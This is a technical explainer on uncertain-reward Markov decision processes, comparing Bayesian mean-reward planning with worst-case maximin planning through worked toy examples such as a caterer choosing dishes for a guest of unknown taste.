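# Uncertain-Reward Markov Decision Processes: Planning Without Knowing the True Reward

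## What an uncertain-reward decision process is, and who knows the reward

An uncertain-reward Markov decision process (URMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice in which someone knows how actions change the world but not what the outcomes are worth. This may be the decision-maker, who must act anyway, or an observer who tries to infer a decision-maker's goals. The model modifies the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard description of sequential decisions in operations research since the 1950s and, more recently, in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error.

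The modification is useful because a system's dynamics tend to stay the same across users and can be learned from data, whereas rewards depend on what a particular user wants. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, called the observability of reward a "convenient fiction", true only where success has a simple objective measure. They gave three reasons why people struggle to specify a reward. First, it requires exact numbers, and decision analysts have long known that people find it very hard to quantify the strength of their preferences precisely. Second, it requires a number for every state and every action. Third, people easily confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-run value, since a state can look good merely because other good states can be reached from it.

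### The ordinary Markov decision process

An MDP has a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A. At each step the process is in some state s, the decision-maker chooses an action a, and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The move brings a reward r(s, a, s′), which can be negative. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a medical example in which the states are a patient's possible health conditions and the actions are the feasible treatments. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

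A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward t steps from now by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. If each step is a day and γ = 0.9, tomorrow's reward counts for nine tenths of today's, and a reward ten days away counts for about a third. The weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so a reward of 1 every day forever is worth 10 in total. A γ close to 1 gives future rewards more weight, but it also makes the problem harder to solve, because the running time of most algorithms grows with 1/(1 − γ).

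A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind may consult the whole history of past states and actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, and a deterministic one always picks the same action there instead of drawing from a set of probabilities. The value V(π) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards that it collects, averaged over the possible starting states and over the chances along the way. For a known reward, a basic theorem makes life easy: some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal, so memory and dice bring no advantage. The proof goes through the Bellman equation, which defines the best attainable value v(s) of each state by looking one step ahead:

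v(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′)], summed over next states s′.

The best action in s is whichever one attains the maximum. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change which policies are optimal, so rewards are meaningful only relative to one another.

### Putting a set in place of the reward

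Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write a URMDP as a seven-part tuple, (S, A, P, γ, Θ, p, r). The first four parts are the same as in an ordinary MDP, and everyone involved knows them. The other three describe the uncertainty about the reward.

Θ is a finite set of reward parameters, and each parameter θ stands for one hypothesis about the true reward. A parameter can be a label or a list of numbers. In the small random MDPs that Chan and colleagues simulated, θ listed the rewards for leaving three of the ten states, each with four possible values, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 parameters. In one of their driving simulations, θ was a single weight, the importance of keeping to a target speed, with four possible values.

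The function r now takes θ as an extra input: r_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a if θ is the true parameter. Fixing θ gives an ordinary MDP. An uncertain reward differs from a random one because the true θ stays the same throughout the process. A slot machine with published odds pays at random, but its average payout per pull is known, so an ordinary MDP can use that average as the reward. Uncertainty about θ does not average out over many pulls, because θ is the same for every pull.

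The last part, p, is the prior, a probability distribution held before any evidence comes in. Chan and colleagues define it as a joint distribution over starting states and reward parameters, so it also replaces the MDP's usual starting distribution. Summing p over the parameters gives the probability of each starting state, and summing it over the starting states gives the prior over Θ alone. The joint form matters when the starting state and the parameters are related. Suppose a taxi driver's passengers start from the airport or from a park, and want either speed or comfort. Let p put 0.4 on airport and speed, 0.1 on airport and comfort, 0.2 on park and speed, and 0.3 on park and comfort. The probability that a passenger wants speed is 0.6, but it is 0.8 for a passenger at the airport and 0.4 for one at the park, so the starting state is evidence about θ before anyone has acted. If the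 starting state and the parameters are independent, p is the product of a starting distribution and a prior over Θ.

### The same model under other names

Chan and colleagues cite three earlier works for the URMDP, which use different names because different things are unknown in each. In *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001) looked for the policy that does best under the worst model in a set. They used "uncertain" to describe the model of the process in general, not its reward in particular. They showed that the problem is NP-hard, which means there is probably no efficient method for all cases. They also showed that it becomes tractable when the set of models is convex, so that any blend of two models in the set is also in the set.

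The imprecise-reward MDP, or IRMDP, made the reward the focus. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* replaces the single reward function in an ordinary MDP's tuple with a set of feasible reward functions. This set is usually a polytope, a region enclosed by finitely many linear inequalities, such as "this state is worth between 2 and 5" or "this state is worth more than that one". It contains infinitely many rewards, unlike the finite Θ of Chan and colleagues, and has no prior. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) also uses the term "reward-uncertain MDPs". The third work on the list, a 2017 technical report by Nishant Desai at Berkeley, has both uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions in its title.

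Another name, "reward-robust MDPs", comes from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up under the worst case. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) uses it for processes whose transitions are known but whose reward is not. The short form "uncertain MDP", however, has come to refer to uncertain transitions. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), it means a process with a set of admissible transition functions, and the defining tuple contains no reward. A reader who meets the short form should check which part of the process is unknown, because the mathematics of the two cases is very different.

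### Value is linear in the reward

The difference comes down to one property, on which Grand-Clément builds his whole treatment of uncertain rewards: with known dynamics, the value of a policy is a linear function of the reward. The derivation takes three steps. Fix a policy π, and let r(s, a) stand for the expected immediate reward of action a in state s, that is, the average of r(s, a, s′) over the possible next states. The value is the expectation of a discounted sum, and the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations:

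V(π) = Σ γᵗ · E[r(sₜ, aₜ)], summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

The expected reward at step t is the reward of each state-action pair times the probability that the process is at that pair at step t:

E[r(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · r(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a).

The reward r(s, a) does not depend on t. One can therefore put the second line into the first, change the order of the two sums, and collect everything except the reward into a single number for each pair:

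f(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t,

V(π) = Σ f(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a).

Changing the order is valid because finite rewards and a discount factor below 1 keep both sums finite. Each number f(s, a) is a visitation frequency of the policy, meaning the discounted expected number of times it takes action a in state s. Regan and Boutilier use that name in their work on elicitation, while Grand-Clément calls them "state-action frequencies" and Derman and colleagues call them "occupancy measures". For any policy, these frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ).

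A small process, adapted from one of Grand-Clément's examples, illustrates these frequencies. The process starts in a hub, moves to a good place or a bad place, then returns to the hub and repeats. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the policy's action in the hub leads to the good place with probability 0.7. The process is in the hub at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the hub's frequency is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26. The odd steps have a total weight of about 4.74, of which the good place gets 70 per cent, or 3.32, and the bad place gets 1.42. The policy is therefore worth 3.32 if only visits to the good place earn a reward of 1, and 1.42 if only visits to the bad place do. If a visit to either place earns 0.5, the policy is worth 2.37, exactly halfway between those two values. The same frequencies give the policy's value under every reward, so the process doesn't have to be simulated again when the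 reward changes.

For a set of frequencies to be possible, the discounted time in each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all state-action pairs, including its own. These linear equations, together with the requirement that no frequency is negative, define a polytope whose corners correspond to stationary deterministic policies. Dividing f(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives the probability of action a there, which recovers a stationary policy from its frequencies. (In a state that the policy never reaches, any action will do.) Policies and frequencies are thus two descriptions of the same object. The reward function determines how much a policy is worth but does not affect which frequencies are possible.

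This comparison no longer works when the transitions are unknown. The equations for the frequencies contain P, so the polytope changes with P, and computing a policy's value from P involves inverting a matrix, which is nonlinear. If the reward depends on the next state and both the reward and the transitions are unknown, even the expected immediate reward is a product of two unknown quantities.

A policy's value is linear in the reward, but it is linear in θ only if the reward is also linear in θ. This holds in the driving simulations of Chan and colleagues, where the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from the middle of the lane, with θ as the weights. If r_θ contained the square of θ, a policy's value would be a curved function of θ. The best attainable value, unlike the value of a single policy, is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, one for each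 deterministic policy. Regan and Boutilier draw it as a line that bends upwards wherever a different policy becomes the best.

### The caterer

The simplest uncertain-reward processes have one state. For example, a caterer serves the same guest every day and chooses between spicy, mild and plain food. Nothing carries over from one day to the next, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The guest's taste is either θ1 or θ2 and never changes. The table gives the reward for one day.

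| Dish | Reward under θ1 | Reward under θ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spicy | 10 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 6 |
| Plain | 4 | 4 |

With a single state, the visitation frequencies depend only on how often the caterer serves each dish, and they add up to 10. A caterer who knows that the taste is θ1 serves spicy food every day, so that dish has frequency 10, the others have frequency 0, and the value is 10 × 10 = 100. A caterer who knows that the taste is θ2 serves mild food every day, for a value of 10 × 6 = 60. These are the highest values any caterer can achieve under θ1 and θ2.

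### Who knows the parameter

Nothing in the seven-part tuple settles who knows θ, and two quite different problems fit it.

In one of them, the planner (the procedure that produces the policy) is given θ. Chan and colleagues write such a planner as a function d that maps each parameter θ in Θ to a policy d(θ). They have in mind a person who knows their own preferences, the informed planner, and a robot, the observer, which does not know θ and tries to infer it from some of the person's behaviour. This task is called inverse reinforcement learning. The prior belongs to the observer, because the planner already knows θ.

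In the other problem, the planner is uninformed and must choose a policy without knowing θ. Grand-Clément describes a decision-maker who knows the transitions but knows only that the reward lies in a certain set. In their elicitation paper, Regan and Boutilier name three sources of limits on the reward: bounds that a user or an expert supplies beforehand, answers to questions about preferences, and observations of what the user does. The third source connects the two problems, because a robot that has watched a person and narrowed down θ, but not identified it exactly, is an uninformed planner when it acts on that person's behalf.

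Chan and colleagues study the first problem, and researchers in robust planning study the second. The shared definition can lead readers to carry results from one to the other, even though the two kinds of planner choose from different options. The uninformed caterer who wants a fixed dish has three options. The informed caterer can assign any of the three dishes to θ1 and any of the three to θ2, which makes nine possible planners. The three that ignore the parameter are the uninformed caterer's options.

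The word "irrational" needs the same care. Chan and colleagues call a planner irrational if it returns a suboptimal policy for at least one value of the parameter θ it receives, and rational otherwise. Every fixed menu the uninformed caterer could choose fails this test, because spicy food is suboptimal under θ2, mild food under θ1, and plain food under both. Any mixture of dishes fails too. The caterer has made no mistake, though, and is only missing a fact. The definition suits people who know what they want, but it isn't useful for judging a planner who does not know θ.

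In Grand-Clément's set-up, such a planner's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so an uninformed caterer never finds out whether the guest enjoyed the meal. Each policy has two values, one under θ1 and one under θ2, and the policy with the higher value under θ1 may have the lower value under θ2. The caterer therefore needs a rule for comparing pairs of values. The rule could be to average each pair with the prior as weights, compare only the lower value in each pair, or compare how far each value falls below its maximum of 100 or 60.

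## Averaging over the prior

To average over the prior, the caterer needs q, the prior probability that the guest's taste is θ1, which is not in the table of rewards. Serving spicy food every day is worth 100 under θ1 and nothing under θ2, so its expected value is 100q. Mild food has an expected value of 60(1 − q), and plain food is worth 40 whatever q is. On the Bayesian view, the caterer should serve the dish with the highest expected value.

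The view comes from expected-utility theory. In the 1940s and 1950s, John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Planning in an ordinary MDP already averages over random transitions in this way, so using a different rule for an unknown reward needs a justification.

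Another argument needs weaker assumptions about the planner. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better under one parameter and no worse under any other. Choosing a policy that is not Pareto-optimal would be wasteful under any rule. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove for two sets of goals that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of its two values. Their geometric proof uses the fact that a planner can toss a coin at the outset to choose between policies. The attainable pairs of values therefore fill a convex region, and each point on its outer edge is the furthest point in some direction. The caterer's region has outer corners at (100, 0), (40, 40) and (0, 60). Serving spicy food forever with probability 0.4, and mild food forever otherwise, gives (40, 36), which is worse than plain food under θ2 and no better under θ1.

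So a planner that avoids waste acts as if it had a prior, whether or not it uses one explicitly. But the argument does not show that the prior's weights should match anyone's beliefs, and a planner may well doubt its prior.

### Why the mean reward is enough

A short proof shows that averaging over the prior does not require evaluating every policy under every parameter if θ affects only the reward, the starting state is independent of θ, and the planner receives no evidence about θ while acting. The small random MDPs of Chan and colleagues, for example, have ten states and two actions, so this avoids evaluating 1,024 stationary deterministic policies under each of 64 parameters.

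The expected value of a policy π is the average of its values under the different parameters:

E[V(π)] = Σ p(θ) · V_θ(π), summed over θ.

Each V_θ(π) is a sum of visitation frequencies times rewards, so

The expected value of a policy π under the prior p(θ) is E[V(π)] = Σ p(θ) · Σ f(s, a) · r_θ(s, a), where the outer sum is over θ and the inner sum is over pairs (s, a).

The frequencies f(s, a) depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on θ. They can therefore move outside the sum over θ:

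E[V(π)] = Σ f(s, a) · r̄(s, a), where r̄(s, a) = Σ p(θ) · r_θ(s, a).

Here r̄ is the mean reward, and the last line is the value of π in an ordinary MDP whose reward is r̄. The equality holds for every policy, including those that use memory or chance, so the two problems rank all policies identically. As in any MDP, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. Standard methods will find it, such as value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge. The size of Θ affects only how much computation the mean requires.

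Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this result for a program that watches an expert, forms a probability distribution over the expert's possible rewards and must then choose one policy. They showed that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected value from every state at once. Their distribution is a posterior because the evidence arrives before the program acts, but the proof works for any distribution that stays fixed while the program acts. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the result beyond finite sets to general reward distributions.

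Ramachandran and Amir also made a stronger, false claim. They recorded a policy's loss in each state as a list of numbers and stated that the mean-reward policy minimises the expected size of the list under every standard measure of size (every p-norm). This is true if size means the sum of the losses, but not if it means the largest loss. A counterexample has two equally likely parameters, θ1 and θ2, and two unconnected states, A and B. In state A, one action loses 10 only under θ2, and the other loses 10.5 only under θ1. In state B, the better action loses 10 only under θ1. The mean-reward policy takes the first action in A, because an expected loss of 5 is less than 5.25. It then loses 10 in one of the two states whichever parameter is true, so its expected largest loss is 10. Taking the other action in A would put both losses under θ1 and reduce the expected largest loss to 5.25. The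 main result still holds, because a planner with a fixed starting distribution has a single expected value to maximise.

### The caterer's thresholds

For the caterer, the mean rewards per day are 10q for spicy food, 6(1 − q) for mild and 4 for plain. Plain beats mild when q > 1/3, and spicy beats plain when q > 0.4, so mild is best below 1/3, plain between 1/3 and 0.4, and spicy above 0.4. At each threshold, two dishes tie, and any mixture of them does equally well.

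| q | Always spicy | Always mild | Always plain | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 48 | 40 | Mild |
| 0.35 | 35 | 39 | 40 | Plain |
| 0.45 | 45 | 33 | 40 | Spicy |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 40 | Spicy |

Plain food is suboptimal under both tastes but is still the best choice for some beliefs. At q = 0.45, the guest is more likely to have taste θ2, which favors mild food, but the caterer should serve spicy food because it gains more if the less probable taste is the true one. Planning for the most probable reward can therefore lead to a different choice than planning for the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, which in some conditions amounts to choosing the most probable reward. In random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, the policies from the Bayesian method lost substantially less value. This improvement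 cannot all be attributed to averaging, because the Bayesian method also allowed for mistakes by the expert, which the simulated experts did make.

Averaging the parameters and plugging the result into the reward function is also wrong, unless the reward is linear in θ. If θ is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the reward is θ², the mean reward is 2, but the reward at the mean parameter is 1.

At q = 0.5, always serving spicy food earns 100 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 50. An informed caterer would expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. The difference of 30, known as the expected value of perfect information, is the most the uninformed caterer should pay to learn the guest's taste before starting.

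### When the transitions depend on θ as well

The proof moved f(s, a) outside the sum over θ. If θ also affects the transitions, the frequencies depend on θ and that step is no longer valid. Averaging the transitions along with the rewards still produces an ordinary MDP, but a policy's value in that MDP can differ from its expected value under the prior.

Suppose a firm owns a machine that earns 1 a day while it runs, with γ = 0.9. Under θ1 the machine never breaks, and under θ2 it breaks for good after the first day. The two parameters are equally likely, and someone offers the firm 3 for the machine. Keeping it is worth 10 under θ1 and 1 under θ2, or 5.5 on average, so the firm should refuse. In the averaged MDP, the machine has an even chance of breaking every night, which makes it worth 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, so the firm would sell. This value is too low because the averaged MDP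 treats each night's risk as independent, when a machine that survives the first night will never break.

In *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues studied how much performance is lost through such averaging on machine maintenance test problems. The loss tended to rise with the variance among the models' parameters. When the models were very similar, a planner could average them and still come close to the best policy.

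An exact solution is much harder to find than in the reward-only case. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch (2018), in *Computation of weighted sums of rewards for concurrent MDPs*, proved that finding the best stationary policy for a weighted set of MDPs is NP-hard, even for a set of two. They also showed that this policy may have to randomise. A room with two doors shows why. Only one door opens, and it is equally likely to be either. Getting out earns a reward of 1, discounted by γ = 0.9 for each failed attempt. Someone without memory who always tries the same door has an expected value of 0.5. Choosing a door by tossing a fair coin before every attempt raises this to about 0.91. The need to randomise may be rare in practice. In Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch's benchmarks, the best deterministic policy usually did as well as the best randomised policy that their algorithms found.

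Memory helps even more in the room. A person who tries one door and then the other expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, because a door that stays shut is evidence about θ.

### When evidence about θ arrives

The reduction can fail even if the transitions are the same under every parameter, because the agent may observe evidence about θ. A policy that responds to this evidence takes different actions under different parameters, so its visitation frequencies again depend on θ.

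Let q be 0.5, and suppose a supplier offers the caterer a contract that adds 1 to each day's reward but permits only spicy food from then on. If the caterer will never learn anything about the guest, the contract is worth accepting because it raises the expected value from 50 to 60. But suppose the guest will reveal their taste tomorrow. Without the contract, the caterer can serve spicy food today for an expected 5 and the right dish from tomorrow on, which is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. The total is 77, which is more than the contract's 60. Planning with the mean reward misses this advantage because it doesn't account for the caterer changing plans after learning the guest's taste.

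*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses a planner that has the same probability of learning the true reward at every step. Until it learns the reward, the planner should follow an optimal policy for an MDP whose reward combines the mean reward with a bonus for keeping options open. The bonus depends on the best value attainable from a state, averaged over the possible rewards, and the probability of learning the true reward at each step determines how the two terms are weighted. An ordinary MDP suffices because the planner's actions don't affect when it learns the true reward. The problem is harder when the planner sees its own rewards, because it can then also choose actions for what they will reveal.

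### When the starting state is evidence

With a joint prior over starting states and parameters, the planner should average with the prior conditioned on the state s₀ in which it starts:

p(θ | s₀) = p(s₀, θ) / Σ p(s₀, θ′), summed over θ′.

Once s₀ is fixed, the visitation frequencies are the same for every θ, and the proof works as before. Each starting state now has its own mean reward.

The taxi driver's passengers are equally likely to start from the airport, where 80% want speed, or the park, where 40% do. Suppose a fast ride is worth 10 to a passenger who wants speed and 0 to one who wants comfort, and a smooth ride has the opposite values. A driver who ignores the starting point assigns a probability of 0.6 to the passenger wanting speed and always drives fast, for an expected reward of 6. A driver who considers the starting point still drives fast from the airport, for an expected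 reward of 8, but drives smoothly from the park, where a smooth ride has an expected reward of 6 and a fast one 4. This raises the overall expected reward to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.

The driver may now need to remember where the trip began, because the best route onward from a junction can differ between a taxi that started at the airport and one that started at the park. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot make this distinction. If we add the starting point to the description of each state, the usual theorem applies again, and a deterministic stationary policy is optimal in the enlarged MDP.

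### When the parameters are people

θ can also stand for a person, and r_θ for what that person wants. The caterer then serves two guests the same dish, and q is the weight on the first guest's satisfaction. The calculation is the same, so at q = 0.5 the caterer still serves spicy food every day. This was a reasonable bet when there was one guest whose taste was unknown, but now the second guest never gets anything they like.

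The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known justification for weighted sums of this kind. According to the summary of his theorem in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), if the people an agent serves (its principals) hold the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The weights are meaningful only relative to the units of those utilities. Tripling every reward under θ2 would not change what an informed caterer serves, but at q = 0.5 it would change the uninformed caterer's choice from spicy food to mild. A common scale is also needed when the parameters are hypotheses about a single guest.

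Desai and colleagues studied what happens when the principals disagree about how the world works. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. They could split the cake evenly, for 20 each, or agree that Alice gets all of it if it looks red and Bob gets all of it if it looks green. By their own beliefs, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the second agreement, so both prefer it to an even split.

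A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake cannot carry out this agreement. With weight w on Alice, giving her the whole cake scores 30w, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − w). None of these scores depends on the colour, so the colour could only break a tie. The two options in the bet tie only at w = 0.5, where each scores 15 and splitting still scores 20.

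Desai and colleagues proved that the weights of a Pareto-optimal policy must instead shift after each observation. Each principal's weight is proportional to their starting weight times the probability their beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed so far. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice everything then scores 27, while splitting scores 20, so the robot honours the bet.

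The proof uses an imaginary coin toss that selects either Alice's model of the world and her goals, or Bob's model and his. The coin corresponds to θ in a problem where θ affects both the reward and what the robot will observe, and the mean-reward reduction fails in such problems. The shifting weights are the probabilities of the two sides of the coin, which Bayes' rule updates after each observation. If the principals share the same beliefs, every observation is equally probable under both, so the weights stay constant and Harsanyi's formula applies again.

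Desai and colleagues also ran such an agent on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds, while the other wanted goal 2 and believed that a move fails with probability 0.2. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. The second principal gave such a run a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. When moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered that impossible, so their weight immediately fell to zero and could never recover. Desai and colleagues worried that a principal in this position would be tempted to end the cooperation.

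The agreement is also attractive only before the outcome is known. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and Pareto optimality here means that each principal judges the policy by their own beliefs. Alice and Bob expect a combined 54 from the bet, but it yields a total of 30 whatever colour the cake is, while an even split would have yielded 40.

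## Guarding against the worst reward in the set

The Bayesian caterer needs a value for q but may have no good reason to prefer one value to another. Robust planners need no prior and assume only that the true reward lies in a known set. They follow the maximin rule, choosing the policy whose lowest value under any reward in that set is highest. Spicy food every day is worth 0 in the worst case, and so is mild food, whereas plain food is worth 40 under both tastes. A caterer who follows the rule therefore serves plain food and can promise a value of 40 without knowing how common each taste is.

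The rule appeals most to planners whose reward is an estimate of doubtful quality. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, observe that people usually estimate the parameters of an MDP from limited and noisy data, and that a policy tuned to the estimates can do much worse than expected. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, mention rewards learned from human feedback or from a subset of labelled data. In such cases the planner may know how far off the estimate could be, but not how likely each error is.

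### A game against an adversary

The maximin planner solves the problem

max over policies π of min over rewards r in R of V_r(π),

where R is the set of possible reward functions. If Θ is finite, R contains one function r_θ for each parameter. The formula describes a zero-sum game in which the planner commits to a policy, and an adversary who knows the policy then picks the reward that makes it worth least.

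The adversary is usually imaginary, but it can be a real opponent. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, consider a robot that plans a path through an area where an opponent places sensors after the robot has fixed its policy. They write the game as a table with a row for every deterministic policy and a column for every cost function the opponent can choose. The table is usually far too large to write out, but ordinary methods quickly find the best policy for any single cost function. Algorithms that use these methods solved the path-planning problem at least ten times as fast as direct linear programming.

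With known dynamics, the adversary's problem is easy. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the adversary minimises a linear function over R. If R is finite, the adversary compares the policy's value under each reward, and if R is a polytope, it solves a linear program.

### Memory, chance and the starting state

Grand-Clément proves that if R is compact (closed and bounded, as every finite set is), some stationary policy achieves the best guarantee. For any policy with memory, there is a stationary policy with the same visitation frequencies, so the two have the same value under every reward and the same worst case. Memory therefore doesn't help a planner that does not observe its rewards.

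Choosing actions at random can raise the worst-case value. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions. Under one possible reward, the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, and under the other, these values are swapped. A policy that takes the first action with probability x has a worst-case value of min(x, 1 − x)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, always taking the same action guarantees a value of 0, while choosing by a fair coin toss at every step guarantees 5.

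The caterer doesn't need to randomize as long as plain food is on the menu. If plain food sells out, serving spicy food with probability 0.375 and mild food otherwise is worth 37.5 under both tastes, whereas either dish alone is worth nothing under one of them. A fixed calendar could replace the randomization if its spicy days carried 37.5 per cent of the total discounted weight, and such a calendar exists whenever γ is at least 0.5. But the policy would no longer be stationary, because the caterer would have to keep count of the days.

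In an ordinary MDP, one policy is optimal from every starting state, but a maximin planner may have no such policy. Grand-Clément shows this with two states, A and B, and rewards that depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1. He sets γ = 0, so only the first reward counts. In A, one action gives 1 − t and the other always gives −1, so the planner takes the first. In B, a safe action gives 0 and a gamble gives 2t − 1. A planner who is sure to start in B should play safe, because the gamble gives −1 if t = 0.

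Suppose a fair coin decides between A and B. If the planner always plays safe in B, the adversary sets t = 1 and the guaranteed expected reward is 0. If the planner gambles half the time in B, the average reward there is t − 0.5, which rises with t as fast as the reward in A falls. The gamble therefore offsets any drop in A's reward, and the overall expected reward is 0.25 for every t.

This creates a conflict over time. A planner that has committed to gambling half the time would rather play safe once it reaches B, because from there the gamble lowers its guarantee from 0 to −0.5. A Bayesian planner with a fixed prior over t would not want to switch, because the optimal policy for the mean reward is best from every state. For convex compact sets, the conflict also disappears if the set is rectangular, meaning the adversary can choose the rewards in each state independently of those in other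 states. The set in the example is not rectangular, because t links the rewards in A and B.

### The least favourable prior

If R is convex as well as compact, it makes no difference who moves first:

max over π of min over r of V_r(π) = min over r of max over π of V_r(π).

This property, called strong duality, follows from a von Neumann-style minimax theorem because the value is linear in the visitation frequencies when the reward is fixed, and linear in the reward when the frequencies are fixed.

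The equation fails for the caterer's set, which contains only two rewards and is not convex. If the adversary had to announce the guest's taste first, it would announce θ2, and the caterer would serve mild food for a value of 60. When the caterer moves first, it can guarantee only 40.

Adding every blend of the two rewards, with weight q on r_θ1 and 1 − q on r_θ2, makes the set convex. This doesn't change any policy's guarantee, because a policy's value under a blend lies between its values under the two original rewards. But an adversary who moves first can now announce any q. The caterer's best reply is worth the largest of 100q, 60(1 − q) and 40. This maximum is lowest, at 40, when q is from 1/3 to 0.4, so the two sides of the equation are now equal.

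Each blend is also the mean reward under a prior that gives θ1 probability q, so the adversary has chosen the prior under which a Bayesian caterer expects the least reward. Statisticians call this the least favourable prior. The maximin policy is always Bayes-optimal for such a prior. It is worth at least the maximin value v under every parameter, so its expected value under the least favourable prior is also at least v. By duality, no policy can have an expected value above v under that prior, so the maximin policy achieves the highest expected value possible.

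The converse does not hold. At q = 1/3, mild food is also Bayes-optimal because it ties with plain food at an expected value of 40, but it guarantees nothing.

A maximin planner thus acts as if it had a prior, but one set by the sizes of the rewards rather than by evidence. Suppose spicy food under θ1 were worth 20 a day instead of 10. The adversary would minimise the largest of 200q, 60(1 − q) and 40, and the least favourable q would fall to about 0.23. The caterer has learned nothing about the guest, yet now plans as if taste θ1 were less likely. The best guarantee rises to about 46, which the caterer gets by serving spicy food with probability 0.23 and mild food otherwise.

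The rule is also sensitive to the zero point of each reward function. Suppose the guest with taste θ2 also enjoys the view, which adds 10 to that day's reward for every dish. Because the addition is the same for every dish, a Bayesian caterer's ranking doesn't change. But each dish is now worth at least 100 under θ2, so θ1 is always the worst case or tied for it, and the maximin caterer switches to spicy food. Anyone who uses the rule must be able to say that a value of 40 is equally good under every parameter.

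### The linear program

For a finite set of rewards, a linear program finds the maximin policy. Its unknowns are the visitation frequencies f(s, a) and one extra number t, the guarantee:

maximise t,

subject to t ≤ Σ f(s, a) · r_θ(s, a) for every θ in Θ,

where the frequencies must be non-negative and satisfy the flow equations that tie them to the dynamics. The inequalities keep t at or below the policy's value under every parameter, so the largest feasible t is the best guarantee. The frequencies that reach it give the maximin policy.

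For the caterer, the three frequencies must add up to 10, and the two inequalities are t ≤ 10·f(spicy) + 4·f(plain) and t ≤ 6·f(mild) + 4·f(plain). The solution puts all 10 on plain food and gives t = 40. Each of the small random MDPs of Chan and colleagues would need 21 unknowns, ten flow equations and 64 reward inequalities, which is a tiny problem for a modern solver.

The solver also returns a multiplier for each reward inequality, which measures how much that inequality limits the guarantee. The multipliers are non-negative and sum to 1, and they form a least favourable prior over the reward parameters. A parameter gets positive weight only if the maximin policy has its lowest value under that parameter, so the multipliers show which parameters make the policy cautious.

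If R is a polytope with infinitely many rewards, duality turns the adversary's minimisation into a maximisation, so the two problems can again be written as a single linear program. Sets with curved boundaries generally lead to other convex programs.

### Why unknown transitions are harder

A policy's guaranteed value is the minimum of a set of linear functions of its visitation frequencies, one for each possible reward. This minimum is concave, so a planner that improves it step by step cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. This holds even if the reward set is not rectangular. If the transitions are unknown, the frequencies also depend on the adversary's choice, and the argument fails.

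In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) construct problems with only two possible transition functions in which a policy beats all of its neighbours but is not the best policy overall. These counterexamples refute earlier papers' claim that projected subgradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in an improving direction, finds a nearly optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps for any compact set. Most researchers who study unknown transitions assume that the set is rectangular, because the general problem is NP-hard.

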